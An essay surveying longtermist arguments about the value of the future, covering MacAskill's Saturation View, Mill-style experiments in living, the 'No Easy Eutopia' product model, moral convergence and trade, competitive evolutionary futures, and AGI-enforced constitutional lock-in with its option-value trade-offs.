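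Another critic coined the term "reified referent" for the supposed mistake. It means an imaginary being that people treat as if it had interests. He describes two people in sealed rooms who will never learn of each other. In one world, the first person has a massage and the second eats a wonderful meal. In the other world, both eat the meal. All these experiences are equally good, so neither person would care which world he was in. On the Saturation View, the first world is still better. The critic thinks anyone who agrees must be imagining an observer who looks into both rooms and gets bored if the experiences are the same.

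But nobody experiences the total welfare of a world either, so a utilitarian who adds it up also seems to need an imaginary observer. The critic replies that the utilitarian counts only what people feel, whereas MacAskill gives less weight to a joy because of a relation nobody feels. That difference is real, but the critic admits to being puzzled by the comparison. Inequality is also a relation that people in sealed rooms cannot feel, yet many think it better for two people to have 6 each than for one to have 2 and the other 10.

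The critic also proposes testing any claim about value by restating it in terms of what somebody feels. Anyone who adopts this test has to give up much more than the belief that variety is valuable in itself. He concludes that truth is valuable only for its effects on experience. By the same test, the loss of the abbey church at Cluny mattered only to people who missed it or would have enjoyed seeing it.

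### Experiments in living

In *Optimization and its Discontents*, the Cosmos Institute, which trains technologists in philosophy, agrees with MacAskill that a future of varied lives is better than one of copies, but disagrees with him about why. It argues that variety matters because people need it to develop and to find out what is worth wanting.

The argument comes from two liberal thinkers, Wilhelm von Humboldt and John Stuart Mill. Humboldt, a Prussian philosopher and education reformer, thought that even the freest person is "thwarted and hindered in his development by uniformity of position". Mill, who took the epigraph to *On Liberty* (1859) from Humboldt, thought that people differ too much in temperament and ability for anyone to work out in advance which way of life will suit them. They learn by trying different ones, which he called "experiments in living", and others can learn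 from the results. Cosmos Institute adds, much as Hayek did, that no planner could collect this knowledge.

Cosmos Institute argues that MacAskill tries to settle too early what people can only learn by living. His formula requires someone to specify how similar two experiences are, how much of the landscape each kind of experience occupies, and how much value it can hold. MacAskill admits that he mostly treats these as mathematical structures that produce the ranking he wants. Cosmos Institute objects that the formula will therefore return his own intuitions. It also quotes Popper: "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". If people keep learning about what is valuable, a ranking of futures made today will leave out values nobody has discovered yet.

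This is a good reason not to build a society around anyone's present map of valuable experiences. It is less clearly a reason to reject the Saturation View. MacAskill offers the view as a plausible candidate, not as something people should believe outright, and its general idea can be used before the map is complete. Someone who accepted the view and thought that most valuable kinds of experience were still unknown would conclude that people should explore. That person and a follower of Mill might recommend much the same policies for a long time.

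They could disagree once the experiments had produced an answer. Suppose that after a thousand years of freedom, nearly everybody has adopted the same way of life because they have found that it suits them best. If variety matters only as a means of discovery, it is no longer needed, except for any use in checking the result. MacAskill would see a serious loss. He suggests that variety may be a public good, something everyone wants but nobody has enough reason to provide alone. Each group might prefer a world with many ways of life but still choose the most popular one for itself, so they might all do better by agreeing to live differently from one another.

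Cosmos Institute also concedes that some futures are much better than others and that there is nothing wrong with comparing them, but it doesn't explain how to do so. A parliament deciding whether to let a company run a trillion copies of one contented mind could not wait for the results of everyone's experiments, because the copies might soon outnumber everybody else.

Mill assumes that people already exist, with their own temperaments, and can try out different lives. Someone who designs minds also chooses their temperaments, and could make a trillion minds that all enjoy the same life. Each might be free to experiment but never want to. To object, a follower of Mill would need a reason to prefer one set of possible people to another before any of them had lived. Cosmos Institute thinks no theorist can work out that kind of ranking in advance.

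## The argument that a near-best future must be aimed at

Mill expected people to discover good ways of living by trying many of them. In *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) doubt that freedom and prosperity would take people most of the way to the best future they could have. They call a future close to the best one a *eutopia*, and compare reaching it to sailing to an uninhabited island. Almost any ship will find a large island nearby, but the crew have to know where they are going to reach a small, distant one.

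MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, uses simple arithmetic to explain why this matters. He supposes that humanity has an 80 per cent chance of surviving this century and that, if it does, the future will on average be 10 per cent as good as it could be. Removing every threat to survival would add 20 per cent × 10 per cent, or 2 per cent of the best feasible value. Making every surviving future as good as possible would add 80 per cent × 90 per cent, or 72 per cent, which is 36 times as much. He is much less sure that anybody knows how to do this, and considers that the strongest argument against his view.

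### Measuring a future by a gamble

A *best feasible future* is one humanity would reach if things went better than in 9,999 cases out of 10,000. A *near-best future* has at least 90 per cent of the value of a best feasible future, and a *mostly-great future* has at least 50 per cent.

Moorhouse and MacAskill define these percentages using gambles. They give extinction a value of 0 and the best feasible future a value of 1. Another future, *F*, has value *p* if a guarantee of *F* is exactly as good as a gamble with probability *p* of the best feasible future and probability 1 − *p* of extinction. A future is therefore mostly great only if a guarantee of it is at least as good as a coin toss between the best feasible future and extinction.

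Moorhouse and MacAskill test this on a future they call *common-sense utopia*. A hundred billion people are alive at any time, all of them wonderfully happy and free to do almost anything that doesn't harm others. They can choose among many cultures, bargaining has replaced war, and the natural world has recovered. Animals and digital minds hardly suffer. Moorhouse and MacAskill think that even this future may have lost most of its attainable value. They admit that this isn't obvious, since it implies that people should hope for a 60–40 gamble between a near-best future and extinction rather than a guarantee of common-sense utopia. In a footnote, they add that hoping for a gamble is different from choosing it, because it may be wrong to take huge risks with other people's lives.

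The measure does not separate how good someone thinks common-sense utopia is from how much they dislike risk. Someone who prefers the gamble only if the chance of winning is at least 95 per cent gives common-sense utopia a value of 0.95. She may think such a utopia is nearly perfect, or she may just think nothing could justify a larger risk of extinction.

The percentages also depend on how bad extinction is. Suppose she rates extinction at 0, common-sense utopia at 40 and the best future at 100, so the utopia achieves 40 per cent of the best. She then reads Burke on the partnership between the dead, the living and the unborn, decides that extinction would be a terrible betrayal, and lowers its rating to −100. Life in the utopia is the same as before, but the utopia is now 140 points above extinction and the best future is 200 points above it, so the utopia achieves 70 per cent and counts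 as mostly great.

Other people may be unable to say which gamble they would prefer, but the method requires a moral view to rank every pair of prospects. MacAskill and Moorhouse call this a "very substantive assumption".

### Flaws that nobody notices

Most people in history lived with grave wrongs, such as slavery and the subjection of women, that many of them did not recognise. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that people with very different moral views also see a catastrophe in the present. Opponents of abortion object to more than 70 million abortions a year. Those who care equally about people everywhere see millions of children dying from preventable diseases, and others are most troubled by factory farming. They disagree about what the catastrophe is, but they can all accept that a rich society may have a terrible flaw that most of its members do not notice.

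Common-sense utopia could have such a flaw too. Its inhabitants might keep digital minds as property, or give them votes and soon have more digital voters than human ones. They might ban the most valuable experiences as unnatural. They might let whoever arrived first claim other star systems, or leave most of the universe empty when it could have supported flourishing lives. Some environmentalists would regard an empty universe as the best outcome, so there is often no choice that is safe on every reasonable moral view. Disagreements about population size and variety cause similar problems.

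### Ten factors at 80 per cent

Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that the value of the future may be a product of separate factors, such as happiness, freedom and variety:

$$V = x_1 \times x_2 \times \dots \times x_N$$

Each factor scores between 0 and 1. If ten factors score 80 per cent each, their average is 80 per cent, but their product is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 per cent of the maximum. One very low score can reduce the product even further. In an example from MacAskill and Moorhouse, five factors score between 0.87 and 0.99 and a sixth scores 0.03. The average is 0.78, but the product is about 0.02.

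They also imagine that each factor is equally likely to land anywhere between 0 and 1. With five factors, the average product is about 0.03, and a future better than 99.9 per cent of the others scores only 0.48. If that counts as the best feasible future, a mostly-great one must score at least 0.24, and only about 1.5 per cent of futures do.

Everyday experience gives the model some support, since someone with good friends, enough money and work she enjoys may still have a fairly poor life if she is in constant pain. But the model's results depend heavily on what a score of 80 per cent means. In the model, a future that is perfect except for scoring 80 per cent on variety has 80 per cent of the best value. By the gamble-based measure, accepting a 19 per cent risk of extinction to correct that one flaw would then be an improvement. Many people would put the acceptable risk at 1 per cent or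 less. For them, the score for variety should be at least 99 per cent, and ten factors at 99 per cent give a product of about 90 per cent, which is a near-best future. Anyone using the model has to set the scores by the risk they would accept, not by a general impression of how free or varied a society is.

The model also treats the factors as independent, but a society that thinks carefully about animals may be more likely to think carefully about digital minds. If ten factors always had the same score, and that score was equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, the average product would be about 0.09. If the factors were independent, it would be about 0.001. Correlation this strong would make the outlook much better, though mostly-great futures would still be unusual.

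If the product model is roughly right, it is a strong argument against narrow targets. A government that raises happiness from 80 to 100 per cent while freedom falls from 80 to 40 lowers the product of the two from 64 to 40 per cent. The model also partly supports Popper's advice to start with the worst problems, because raising a factor from 10 to 20 per cent doubles the product, while raising one from 80 to 90 increases the product by only an eighth. Popper's reformers would do well as long as they could see which factor was lowest, but Moorhouse and MacAskill fear that they often couldn't.

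### Why most moral views make the target small

The product model is only an illustration, so Moorhouse and MacAskill also argue from the general form of moral views. They call a view *fussy* if mostly-great futures are very unlikely unless people try hard to bring about the best outcome, and *easygoing* if such futures are fairly likely anyway.

Some views put no limit on value, and the most plausible of these imply that twice the resources, equally well used, produce twice the value. Humanity could eventually affect about 20 billion galaxies. A perfect civilisation that filled only the Milky Way would therefore achieve about one 20-billionth of what was possible. If the best uses of resources are far better than nearly all others, even a civilisation that filled all 20 billion galaxies would have to use most of its resources in almost exactly the best way to achieve a near-best future.

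Moorhouse and MacAskill think some experiences are probably far more valuable than others. They cite Dostoevsky, who said that a few seconds of the bliss he felt with his epilepsy were worth ten years of life, though they suspect he was exaggerating. In one survey, more than half the respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense. This evidence is thin because it concerns the intensity people remember, while the argument is about value in every possible kind of mind.

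Other views put an upper limit on value. If the limit applies to the whole universe, and the universe contains vast numbers of alien civilisations, humanity can change the total only slightly. Over such a small range, value rises almost in a straight line, even though it eventually levels off. In practice, then, these views are just as fussy as those without a limit about which futures count as near-best.

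A limit on the difference humanity makes is more promising, but how such a view ranks options depends on how it combines good and bad. Suppose *x* units of good are worth *x*/(*x* + 1), and *x* units of harm subtract the same amount. Humanity can produce either 10 units of good and 1 of harm, or 5 units of good and no harm. If the formula applies to good and harm separately, the first option is worth 10/11 − 1/2, or about 0.41, and the second is worth 5/6, or about 0.83. If the formula applies to the good minus the harm, the first option is worth 9/10 and becomes the better one.

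If goods and harms are valued separately, even a very small amount of harm can matter greatly. Suppose a civilisation spreads across all 10²² stars that humanity could affect, and one part in 10²² of its resources, about one star system's worth, produces something bad. If one star system of good is enough to get halfway to the upper limit of value, then one star system of harm gets halfway to the lower limit. The civilisation would lose half of the attainable value, even though almost none of its members would ever encounter the harm.

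Subtracting the harm first gives an easygoing view, which Moorhouse and MacAskill think is implausible. If a million galaxies of misery exactly balance some larger number of happy galaxies, adding one utopian star system raises the whole from no better than extinction to mostly great. Such a view may also imply that extinction is preferable if there is no limit on how bad the future can be. But fussy views have serious problems too. On a fussy view with no limit on how good the future can be, a 0.001 per cent chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, is better than a guaranteed common-sense utopia. Someone who finds that absurd may reasonably accept the oddities of an easygoing view.

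People who are unsure which view is right also have to decide how much weight each one gets, and the method they use can reverse their choice. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare two plans:

| Outcome | Cautious plan | Ambitious plan |
|---|---|---|
| Near-best future | 5% | 70% |
| Common-sense utopia | 90% | 0% |
| Extinction | 5% | 20% |
| Dystopia | 0% | 10% |

The cautious plan is far better if people assume that every view has the same amount at stake between extinction and the best future, but the ambitious plan is far better if they compare the views in pairs, matching them on the goods or harms that both treat alike. Moorhouse and MacAskill don't claim to know which method is right.

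### Whether people would come to agree

People can hit a small target if they learn where it is and aim for it. Very few ways of shaping metal produce an aeroplane, but engineers build thousands of aeroplanes. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), the sequel, examines whether most people with power would come to hold the right moral view and act on it.

People already agree that health, wealth and freedom are good. But these things help with almost any goal, so the agreement may end once people have plenty of them, as it does for the passengers in Alexander's railway comparison.

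Past moral progress gives some hope, but people naturally see a history that led to their own values as progress. Much of that progress also happened because people who were badly treated could protest or revolt, as the slaves of Saint-Domingue did. Chickens can't do either, and people could design digital minds that never complain.

Forethought expects very capable artificial intelligence to help correct people's factual mistakes and bad reasoning, but doubts that most people would follow its advice. For example, a man may suspect that after years of moral reflection he would spend his money on strangers, and still buy his partner a birthday present. Great wealth might make people more generous once they had everything they wanted for themselves, but so far its effect has been modest. Billionaires give away about $50 billion a year, or 6 per cent of what their fortunes would earn at a 5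 per cent return.

Forethought's main argument is that agreement is unlikely whether or not there are objective moral truths. If there are, they may be so strange that people refuse to act on them or avoid learning them. If there are none, people who reflect from different starting points have little reason to reach the same conclusions. Even two committed utilitarians would have to agree on exactly which experiences were best and which kinds of brain or computer produced them most efficiently. Agreement this precise looks unlikely, but people need it only if the range of near-best futures is as narrow as *No Easy Eutopia* claims.

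### Trade between groups with different aims

Forethought puts more hope in trade. A millionaire who loves Roman coins can end up with most of the coins that show Julius Caesar, despite having only a tiny share of the world's money, because other people care less about those coins. Groups with different moral views could make similar bargains. Those who want common-sense utopia could have the Milky Way, and a small group of total utilitarians could have all the other galaxies. Each group would get nearly everything it wanted. People who value only bliss and people who value wisdom might agree to create minds that have both.

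Trade works less well between groups that want as much as possible of the same thing. Two utilitarians who disagree about the best experience would both want every galaxy, so neither has much to offer the other. Worshippers of rival gods may gain less from bargaining with each other than with an environmentalist. Trade also fails if a few people hold all the power, because the right moral view may have no supporters among them. It can fail even when power is widely shared, if a majority bans something that only a minority values.

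Threats could do more damage than any of these. If Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, she can threaten to mistreat huge numbers of them unless he gives her what she wants. Bob loses if he gives in, and if he refuses and she carries out the threat, the world becomes worse than if they had never been able to bargain. Researchers have published little about such threats, partly because they worry that publishing more could encourage people to make them, and Forethought says it has not studied them in depth either. Since on many moral views harm matters more than good, even a few threats could cancel most of the gains from trade.

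These arguments made MacAskill more hopeful overall. In *What We Owe the Future* he had put the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, at less than 1 per cent of what it could be. After considering agreement and trade, he raised this to nearly 10 per cent, and later settled on 5 to 10 per cent. These estimates are his personal judgement, and nobody can check them against past cases.

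People might also reach a near-best future without anybody aiming at it, much as bakers feed a city by trying to earn a living. Forethought replies that people who want something only as a means usually stop sooner than people who want it for its own sake. Someone who reads books to be well informed will own fewer than someone who wants to own as many as possible. Self-interest also gives people little reason to create good lives for others when they gain nothing from it.

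### Futures that nobody chooses

Agreement and trade matter only if people's choices decide what happens. Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* describes an *evolutionary future*, in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen.

His main historical example is farming. Farmers could get more food from an acre than hunter-gatherers could, so their numbers grew and they tended to win fights over land. Over thousands of years, hunter-gatherers died, moved away or took up farming. Early farmers were more malnourished and had more diseases than the people they replaced, so most people would probably have rejected the change if given the choice. In future, digital minds that copied and modified themselves might compete in the same way, gradually losing any trait that did not help them work or spread.

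Assadi names three conditions that could prevent this:

- A world government could ban practices that give a competitive advantage but that people don't want.
- Independent states or groups could coordinate without a government above them. In the 1970s the fishers of Alanya in Turkey limited licences, drew lots for numbered fishing spots and moved along one spot each day, and they enforced the rules themselves.
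- Defence could be so much easier than attack that groups could safely ignore their rivals. The Andaman Islanders kept their way of life partly because farmers could not reach them.

If competition is bound to decide the future when all three are missing, the probability of an evolutionary future is at least

$$P(\text{no } W)\times P(\text{no } C \mid \text{no } W)\times P(\text{no } D \mid \text{no } W,\ \text{no } C)$$

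where *W* is a world government, *C* is strong coordination and *D* is a strong advantage for defence. The bar means "given that". Someone who puts the three probabilities at 60, 50 and 70 per cent gets a minimum of 21 per cent. If there is also a 10 per cent chance that humanity dies out first, the figure falls to about 19 per cent. Getting the minimum below 1 per cent takes great confidence in at least one condition or a good deal of confidence in several. It would be enough to be more than 99 per cent sure of a world government, or to give each condition an 80 per cent chance of being met if the earlier ones fail. The true probability could still be higher, because a world government might exist and fail to control competition.

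British abolition shows how competition can discourage reform and how wealth can partly overcome this. Rivals who still imported slaves gained at the expense of Britain's sugar colonies, but Britain was rich enough to bear the losses and to press other countries to follow. Assadi thinks people today may be unusually free to accept such losses because they live well above subsistence and because technology changes too quickly for competition to eliminate every inefficient practice. Both conditions could end if growth stopped and populations kept rising.

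He leaves open whether an evolutionary future would be bad, since competition produced much of the present world, including a lot that people value. He is also cautious about remedies. If competition determines history, efforts to stop it may achieve little. A world government could become a tyranny, and it might last a very long time because there would be no freer country for it to compete against or for its subjects to compare it with.

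### The cost of aiming at the wrong future

A small target is easy to miss, even for people aiming at it. Suppose there are twenty visions of the ideal society, each equally likely to be the right one. A society can commit to one of them now, or spend a century investigating. By the end of the century it will have a 50 per cent chance of identifying the right one, but there is a 10 per cent risk that a catastrophe will destroy the society first.

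| Value of a wrong vision | Expected value of committing now | Expected value of investigating first |
|---|---|---|
| 1% of the best (small target) | 6% | 45% |
| 80% of the best (large target) | 81% | 81% |

If the range of near-best futures is wide, a society may as well start building, but if it is narrow, committing now loses most of what the society could expect to achieve. So the narrowness that makes a direction seem necessary is also a reason not to choose a detailed one early. MacAskill accepts this, so he wants people to aim for viatopia rather than a particular ideal society.

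Someone who feels sure of having found the right vision, and believes that nearly every other future is almost worthless, will conclude that no sacrifice is too great to achieve it and that anyone who disagrees is a danger. Popper warned that utopian planners would reason like this.

Forethought considers a version of this worry, that people who don't expect others to adopt their values should seek as much power as they can. It imagines someone who holds a billionth of the world's power and increases it a hundredfold. If nobody else's values converge with hers, she has improved the future by only a tiny fraction of what she could achieve with all the power. If people's values do tend to converge, the future is worth far more to her, and she can probably do more good by making it slightly safer or better for everyone. She should therefore act mainly on the assumption that they converge.

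This is a reasonable answer for most people, but it depends on their having little power to gain. Forethought makes an exception for anyone who could multiply their power enormously, which might include a dictator or the head of a company with a decisive lead in artificial intelligence. Such people would also do the most damage if they aimed at the wrong future.

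## A constitution enforced by artificial intelligence

Household farming survived in Xiaogang in 1978 largely because Mao, who had ended the earlier trial, was dead and provincial leaders chose to protect the villagers. Laws have always depended on people. Rulers die, officials bend the rules, and children form their own opinions. An artificial intelligence might have none of these weaknesses, so a government that put one in charge of its constitution could perhaps commit a society to its values, good or bad, for far longer than any regime has lasted.

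### What counts as lock-in

Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman made the main argument for this possibility in *AGI and Lock-in*, which Forethought's *Carl Shulman* page dates to October 2022. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly an AI that can do any intellectual work a person can. According to Forethought, they define lock-in by how uncertain the long-run outcome is. A feature of the world is locked in at a particular time if it meets two conditions:

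- Before that time, it is notably uncertain how the feature will turn out in the long run.
- After that time, the uncertainty is much smaller, and far fewer outcomes still have more than a trivial probability.

Suppose ten systems of government each have a 10 per cent chance of prevailing in the long run. Two countries race to build AGI, and once one wins, two of the ten systems have a 49 per cent chance each. Lock-in has occurred, even though neither system governs anybody yet and the winner may rewrite its laws many times. Finnveden and colleagues apply the same idea to values. *Global value lock-in* occurs when, before some date, powerful people and organisations could have ended up with many different values, but after it they will almost certainly end up with one of a few.

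### How the enforcement would work

In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill imagines a hegemon, a single dominant military power. It could be a country, a company, an alliance or a world government. It wants to keep a constitution in force indefinitely, and the constitution can be as complicated as its authors like. The plan has four steps:

1. Engineers train an AGI to understand the constitution and to have enforcing it as its goal.
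2. The hegemon gives the AGI the power to do so. The AGI might run the country itself. Alternatively, every police and military robot could obey the constitution, watch for anyone building robots that don't, and refer unclear cases to the AGI.
3. Engineers store copies of the AGI's *weights*, the numbers that determine how it behaves, in several places.
4. The systems that do the daily work will keep learning, and their goals may drift. From time to time, somebody reloads the original AGI to check that they haven't.

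MacAskill compares the last step to a Supreme Court that could summon the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton and ask what they meant.

Keeping several copies of the AGI is much safer than relying on one immortal guardian. Suppose five vaults each hold a copy and each have a 1 per cent chance of burning down in any year, and engineers replace the lost copies every December. All five vaults would burn in the same year only about once in ten billion years. But this calculation assumes that the losses are independent, and any flaw in the original AGI would be present in all five copies.

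A country without worldwide power could do the same within its own borders. The result would last if that country later became the hegemon or could keep its share of the world's power. Two rivals could use the method to enforce a treaty. Suppose each spends a tenth of its income on weapons that only cancel out the other's. Neither dares to disarm alone, but if both armies consisted of machines that could not break the treaty, both countries could spend the money on something else. Each would have to verify that the other's machines would uphold the treaty, so researchers would need to be able to read an AI's goals from its weights.

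Reliable enforcement would have helped some reformers. The planters who ignored London's instructions of 1823 could not have done so under a police force that had no ties to the island and took no bribes.

### Deaths, successors and rivals

MacAskill describes several other developments that could help people keep their values in force, with or without a constitution. One is a very long life. He imagines Stalin uploading his mind to a computer in the 1950s, or training an AI that closely imitated him. Stalin could then have lived indefinitely and filled the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. Drugs that stopped ageing would also have kept him in power, though without the copies.

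Even a ruler who accepted death could design the next generation. MacAskill thinks a future dictator's subjects would more likely approve of him than secretly hate him, as populations in novels about dictatorships usually do, because he would have had them made that way. He would therefore have little need for secret police. A free society might unintentionally do something similar. The physicist Max Planck suggested that science usually advances because older scientists die and younger ones with better views replace them. If moral progress happens in the same way, parents who could choose their children's moral views might stop it by choosing views like their own. If British parents could have done this in 1750, far fewer of their grandchildren might have signed petitions against the slave trade.

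People may also learn to alter their own minds. A believer could make his faith immune to evidence, and a party member could prove her loyalty by making it irreversible. MacAskill worries that ordinary people, not only fanatics, might come under pressure to give themselves a permanent horror of whatever their neighbours condemned. Some of these changes would also remove any motive to reverse them, as when someone chooses to obey a religious teacher and to want to go on obeying.

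Rulers could also face fewer surprises. New inventions have often upset old powers, but this would stop if there were nothing left to discover. Better forecasting would prevent many blunders, floods and epidemics.

War has removed some regimes that nothing else could, including Nazi Germany with its millions of forced labourers, but a world government would face no foreign army. MacAskill expects AGI to concentrate power in one country or alliance, because its capabilities may grow at an accelerating rate. For example, a country's capabilities might double in 12 months, then in 6, then in 3, and so on, while a rival follows the same path three months behind. The leader would be about 1.2 times as capable when the rival starts, and four times as capable 20 months later. MacAskill fears that a person who ended up in sole control would be more sadistic, narcissistic and ruthless than most people,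 since such people are more likely to seek that much power. That ruler would also never have to listen to anyone who disagreed.

Power could become fixed without a hegemon if defence became much easier than attack, as it was for the Andaman Islanders. On Earth, castles and trenches gave defenders an advantage only until attackers found a way past them. Star systems may be easier to hold. *Beyond Existential Risk* points to the distances involved, the difficulty of hitting a target light years away, and the defenders' ability to surround themselves with dust or threaten to destroy whatever the attacker wants. If so, the first owners of the stars could keep them indefinitely. Allocating stars by first arrival would favour whichever groups were powerful at the time, and auctioning them would favour the rich.

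The division of the stars could come soon after AGI. MacAskill estimates that a few minutes or hours of the Sun's total output would probably be enough to send small spacecraft at close to the speed of light to every star system in the Milky Way and to the galaxies beyond. Hutchinson (2026), in *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?*, suggests that later and faster craft might overtake the first ones. That is a good objection if the first settlers set out slowly, but nobody can go much faster than settlers already travelling at nearly the speed of light.

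### From ten years to a million

A ruler would not need all this technology at once. A government that could secure itself for 10 years might use that time to find a way to stay in power for another 20, then use those 20 to secure the next 40. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity", after the speed a rocket needs to escape a planet's gravity.

Whether it works depends on how the risk of losing power changes. Suppose a government has a 5 per cent chance of falling in its first decade. The table compares three cases. In the first, the risk stays at 5 per cent every decade. In the other two, the government secures itself for periods that double in length, and the risk per period either stays at 5 per cent or halves each time.

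| Years since the start | 5% risk per decade | 5% risk per period | Risk per period halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| 150 | 46% | 81% | 91% |
| 1,270 | 0.1% | 70% | 90% |
| 1.3 million | practically zero | 42% | 90% |

If the risk stays the same every decade, the government is very unlikely to last a thousand years. If the risk halves each period, it has about a 90 per cent chance of lasting forever, although it could guarantee very little at the start. The arithmetic does not show which of these a real government would achieve, but no ruler in history has come close to the last column.

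The decisive event could therefore happen long before anyone builds an AGI. MacAskill thinks the founders of the United States may already have caused one. The liberal values in the constitution they wrote in 1787 have survived in recognisable form for more than two centuries. If the United States is first to build superintelligence and writes those values into the institutions that follow, the founders will have influenced the rest of history.

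MacAskill more easily shows that people would want to entrench their values. In the 13th century, Pope Innocent III launched a crusade against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France. The crusade killed about 200,000 of them, and Catharism had disappeared from Europe by 1350. Gentler people can have a similar motive. A liberal who declined a chance to entrench democracy would accept some risk that fascists would one day take over, and a fascist could make the same argument about liberals.

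### How much this century might settle

In August 2025 MacAskill estimated that the variance in the value of the future would fall by about a third this century. *Variance* measures how widely the possible outcomes are spread, so it falls as people learn, or decide, which will happen. He expected most of the reduction to come from causes other than human extinction or AI taking control from humanity.

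A third of the variance is a large share, but resolving it would still leave much uncertain. Suppose the future will be worth either 0 or 100, with equal probability, so its variance is 50², or 2,500. If the events of this century are equally likely to raise the chance of the good outcome to 79 per cent or lower it to 21 per cent, the variance falls by about a third either way, to about 1,660. People in 2100 would have good reason to celebrate or despair, but the less likely outcome would still occur about one time in five.

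MacAskill has since made similar claims in other terms. In *Beyond Existential Risk*, from January 2026, he and his co-author consider lock-in this century reasonably likely, and at least as likely as extinction. They define lock-in strictly, as civilisation entering a state it is extremely unlikely ever to leave, or starting on a path towards one. He replied to Hutchinson's post that May, putting the probability of an event by 2100 that meaningfully affects the long-term value of civilisation at more than 50 per cent. He put the probability of an event that stops life from Earth ever reaching the stars at less than 1 per cent. These numbers measure different things, so they don't show whether he has become more confident. He also accepted that the first figure would be lower if it covered only events whose effects people could predict to be good or bad.

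### Achievements worth keeping

People could also use permanence to protect what they have achieved. France abolished slavery in its colonies in 1794, and Napoleon restored it eight years later. If slavery had a 1 per cent chance of returning in any century, the chance of it returning at least once in the next 10,000 years would be 63 per cent. A ban that nobody could repeal would remove that risk.

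Such a ban would also leave people free to disagree about almost everything else. A society that permanently banned slavery could still have any religion, economy or style of music that did not require slaves, and it could change most of its other moral beliefs if they turned out to be wrong. If it instead permanently maximised timber, or happiness, it would have to use every forest and every hour for that purpose, and any value missing from its target might be lost.

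Some countries already try to make parts of their constitutions permanent. Germany's constitution of 1949, written in response to the Nazis, forbids any amendment that would remove its protection of human dignity or its basic democratic principles. But German judges and officials have to enforce this ban, and the constitution lapses if the German people freely adopt another. An AGI could enforce such a ban more reliably, and its designers could leave out the provision that lets people replace the constitution.

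The original United States constitution shows how badly this could go. It barred any amendment before 1808 that would have let Congress ban the import of slaves, and it required the states to return people who had escaped from slavery. Officials enforced the return requirement unevenly, and many thousands of people got away. If police robots had enforced the constitution perfectly, hardly anyone would have escaped. Consulting James Madison after his death about how to interpret it would not have helped them much, because he owned slaves.

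Many moral and practical improvements began when somebody broke the rules and was not stopped in time. The rebels of Saint-Domingue and the farmers of Xiaogang both broke the law, and the farmers' secret contract would not have lasted a week under close surveillance. A constitution enforced without exceptions would prevent lynchings and coups, but also acts like these. The people who write it would therefore have to be right about what to allow, because nobody could show that they were wrong by disobeying.

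Even a ban on slavery needs a definition of who can be a slave. Its drafters might protect "persons" and mean only human beings. If engineers later created digital minds that could suffer, an AGI that enforced the drafters' meaning would let people own them. An AGI that extended "persons" to new cases would avoid this mistake, but it would be making moral judgements its designers had not foreseen, so the constitution would be less fixed than it seemed.

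### The value of waiting

*Option value* is what people gain by keeping a choice open until they know more. Suppose a society has to choose between two targets that are equally likely to be right. The future will be worth 100 if it commits to the right one and 10 if it commits to the wrong one. Committing now is therefore worth 55 on average. If the society waits, the delay costs a tenth of the value of the future, but the chance of choosing correctly rises to 80 per cent. Waiting is then worth

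$$0.9 \times (0.8 \times 100 + 0.2 \times 10) = 73.8$$

so the option to wait is worth 18.8 more than choosing now. The society doesn't have to learn a great deal for this to pay. Waiting is better than committing as long as its chance of being right rises from 50 per cent to at least 57. If it learns nothing, however, waiting is worth only 49.5. Waiting also loses most of its advantage if a society that has committed to the wrong target can simply change its mind, so the argument applies mainly to choices that are hard to reverse.

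Other people may not wait. Let *r* be the probability that somebody else seizes control in the meantime and imposes a future worth 10. Waiting is now worth

$$73.8(1-r) + 10r$$

This equals 55 when *r* is about 29 per cent. If *r* is higher, the society should commit at once, even though it has only a 50 per cent chance of being right.

The threshold helps explain why careful people might hurry. Two governments that were neither greedy nor fanatical could both prefer to spend fifty years thinking about their values. But if each thought there was a 30 per cent chance that the other would act first, each would have a reason to commit immediately, and this distrust would grow as each saw the other prepare.

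They might do better to reduce the danger. Suppose a treaty leaves each country 5 units worse off but lowers *r* from 30 to 10 per cent. Waiting is then worth about 62, with those 5 units subtracted, so it is again better than committing. *Beyond Existential Risk* suggests several such measures, including limits on the computing power available for AI and a temporary ban on claiming resources in space. It also suggests ways to improve a permanent decision that is going to happen anyway. Governments could make sure that no single country or company dominates the institutions governing AGI, and could keep ideologues from helping to design them.

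### Fixing the procedure for change

A society could fix the procedure for changing its goals rather than the goals themselves. An AGI might enforce free elections, free speech and the right to emigrate, and leave everything else to the voters. *Beyond Existential Risk* also recommends reauthorisation clauses, under which major laws and treaties lapse unless people renew them. These clauses matter most when people are divided or indifferent, because a law then expires even if nobody makes the effort to repeal it. By contrast, a law with a clause against repeal will survive nearly any change of opinion.

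A procedure can also make impulsive changes harder. Suppose a fashionable mistake has a 20 per cent chance of winning a vote, and an improvement has an 80 per cent chance. If the constitution requires two independent votes twenty years apart, the mistake's chance falls to 4 per cent and the improvement's to 64 per cent. But the rule also delays every improvement by twenty years, which would have meant another 16 million person-years of slavery for the 800,000 people enslaved in the British colonies.

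No procedure is neutral, since somebody has to decide who gets a vote. The British parliament followed its procedures when it debated the slave trade, but enslaved people had no vote. Digital minds would make the problem worse because their owners could copy them. If every copy could vote, whoever could afford the most computers might win every election, but a constitution that gave copies no vote might permanently exclude most of the population.

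Voters could also use a fair procedure to abolish that same procedure. To prevent this, the constitution has to include at least a few rules that they can't change. In passages that Robin Hanson quotes in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, MacAskill calls this the "lock-in paradox", because people may have to make some institutions and ideas permanent to stop somebody from making a whole set of values permanent. He warns in *Persistent Path-Dependence* that this can go too far. If a world agreed to a few minimal moral rules, they might lead through a series of reasonable steps to a much more complete commitment.

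### Whether a commitment would last

Many people doubt that anybody can affect the very distant future on purpose. Hutchinson has a strong intuition that the effects of most actions wash out, often within years and almost always within millennia. She regards extinction as the clear exception. She accepts that AGI could remove one source of change, the deaths of dictators. But she points out that new technology has often upset the balance of power, and that AGI would bring a lot of new technology very quickly. She isn't sure how far to trust her intuition, because it comes from a world that AGI might make unrecognisable.

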